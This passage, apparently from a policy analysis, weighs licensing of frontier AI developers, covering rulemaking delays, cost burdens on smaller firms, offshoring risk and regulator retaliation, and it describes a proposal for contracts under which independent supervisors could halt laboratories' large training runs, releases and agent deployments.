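- 90 days + 60 days + 90 days = 240 days, or about eight months.

That does not include the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. Approval for a new reporting form can take about seven months before its final review, although some of that work could happen at the same time. Mark and Scher propose that Congress exempt an AI regulator from White House review and public comment.

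Making rules faster by skipping public comment would reduce outside scrutiny. Public comments led the General Services Administration to make major changes to its AI purchasing clause, and secrecy is one of the main complaints about the government's informal review of new models in 2026. Congress could instead let the regulator update technical thresholds quickly but still require public comment on rules that give it new powers. California delegates less than that. A state department will recommend changes to SB 53's definitions each year, but the legislature must enact them.

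### The case against a license

The cost of a license would burden smaller companies most. If review cost a developer $50 million a year, that would be about 1.2 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing to develop models in 2025, but 25 percent of a new company's budget of $200 million. Licensing could therefore reduce competition for the powerful companies it is meant to control.

Legislators can reduce this problem with thresholds, as California and New York have done, but thresholds also create gaps. A small company may find a cheaper way to train a dangerous model, and California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller developers may need further legislation. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest matching the rules to a model's capabilities and letting developers share the cost of supervision. They concede that this would reduce large companies' advantage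 but not remove it, and they argue that the companies under review should not write the rules. Anthropic's draft bill is a good reason for that precaution, although it also complicates the theory that large companies want strict licensing to keep competitors out.

Requiring a license could also push research abroad. The European approach partly addresses this by regulating access to customers, so a developer gains little from moving its computers if it still wants to sell in Europe. But it does not help with a company that uses its best model only for its own research in another country, and it would not slow a foreign government's program. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that democracies can slow development only so far because they need to stay ahead of China.

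An international agreement would be the fullest reply, though Amodei considers the more ambitious ones unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other inspect missile sites. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data center is computing. Cambridge's experience with biotechnology suggests that firms do not always leave when a place regulates them, particularly if the scientists they need are there.

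Licensing would also give officials a new way to punish companies they dislike. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and a regulator that could withhold a license would have even more power over a developer. Clear standards and quick appeals would reduce this risk. The 2026 controls on Anthropic had neither, and they show that companies can face this kind of pressure even without a licensing law.

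### Starting with contracts between laboratories

In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that the leading laboratories begin before legislators finish. As a first step, which would need no agreement, each laboratory would publish who inside it can stop a project, who made each major decision, and how long it spent building a model compared with how long independent reviewers spent checking it.

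The second step would be a contract giving independent supervisors the same access as employees and the power to halt three kinds of activity: training runs above a set amount of computing power, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. A fund that all the participating laboratories paid into would cover the supervisors' salaries. Laboratories could appeal a halt quickly.

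The proposal builds on promises the companies had already made. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same first step. Those evaluators could warn the company or publish their concerns, but could not stop anything. The supervisors' power would begin only once a set number of laboratories had joined, so that the first to sign would not fall behind.

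Banking offers a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks examined one another through a shared clearing house and could expel a member that failed. Government supervision came later. Expulsion was a serious threat because a bank needed the others to do business. A laboratory doesn't need its competitors in the same way, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers to deal only with laboratories that accept supervision. Three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, so they have an interest in its adoption.

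The laboratories might also need section 708 of the Defense Production Act to protect their contract from antitrust claims. That would require the president's approval, which would involve the government in an arrangement meant to start without it.

Even a well-written contract would bind only the laboratories that signed it. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect a laboratory to be most tempted to leave when supervisors want to stop something valuable. It might do so by reorganizing or moving the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues would use the contract to train supervisors and learn which rules work while legislators write a licensing law for everyone else.
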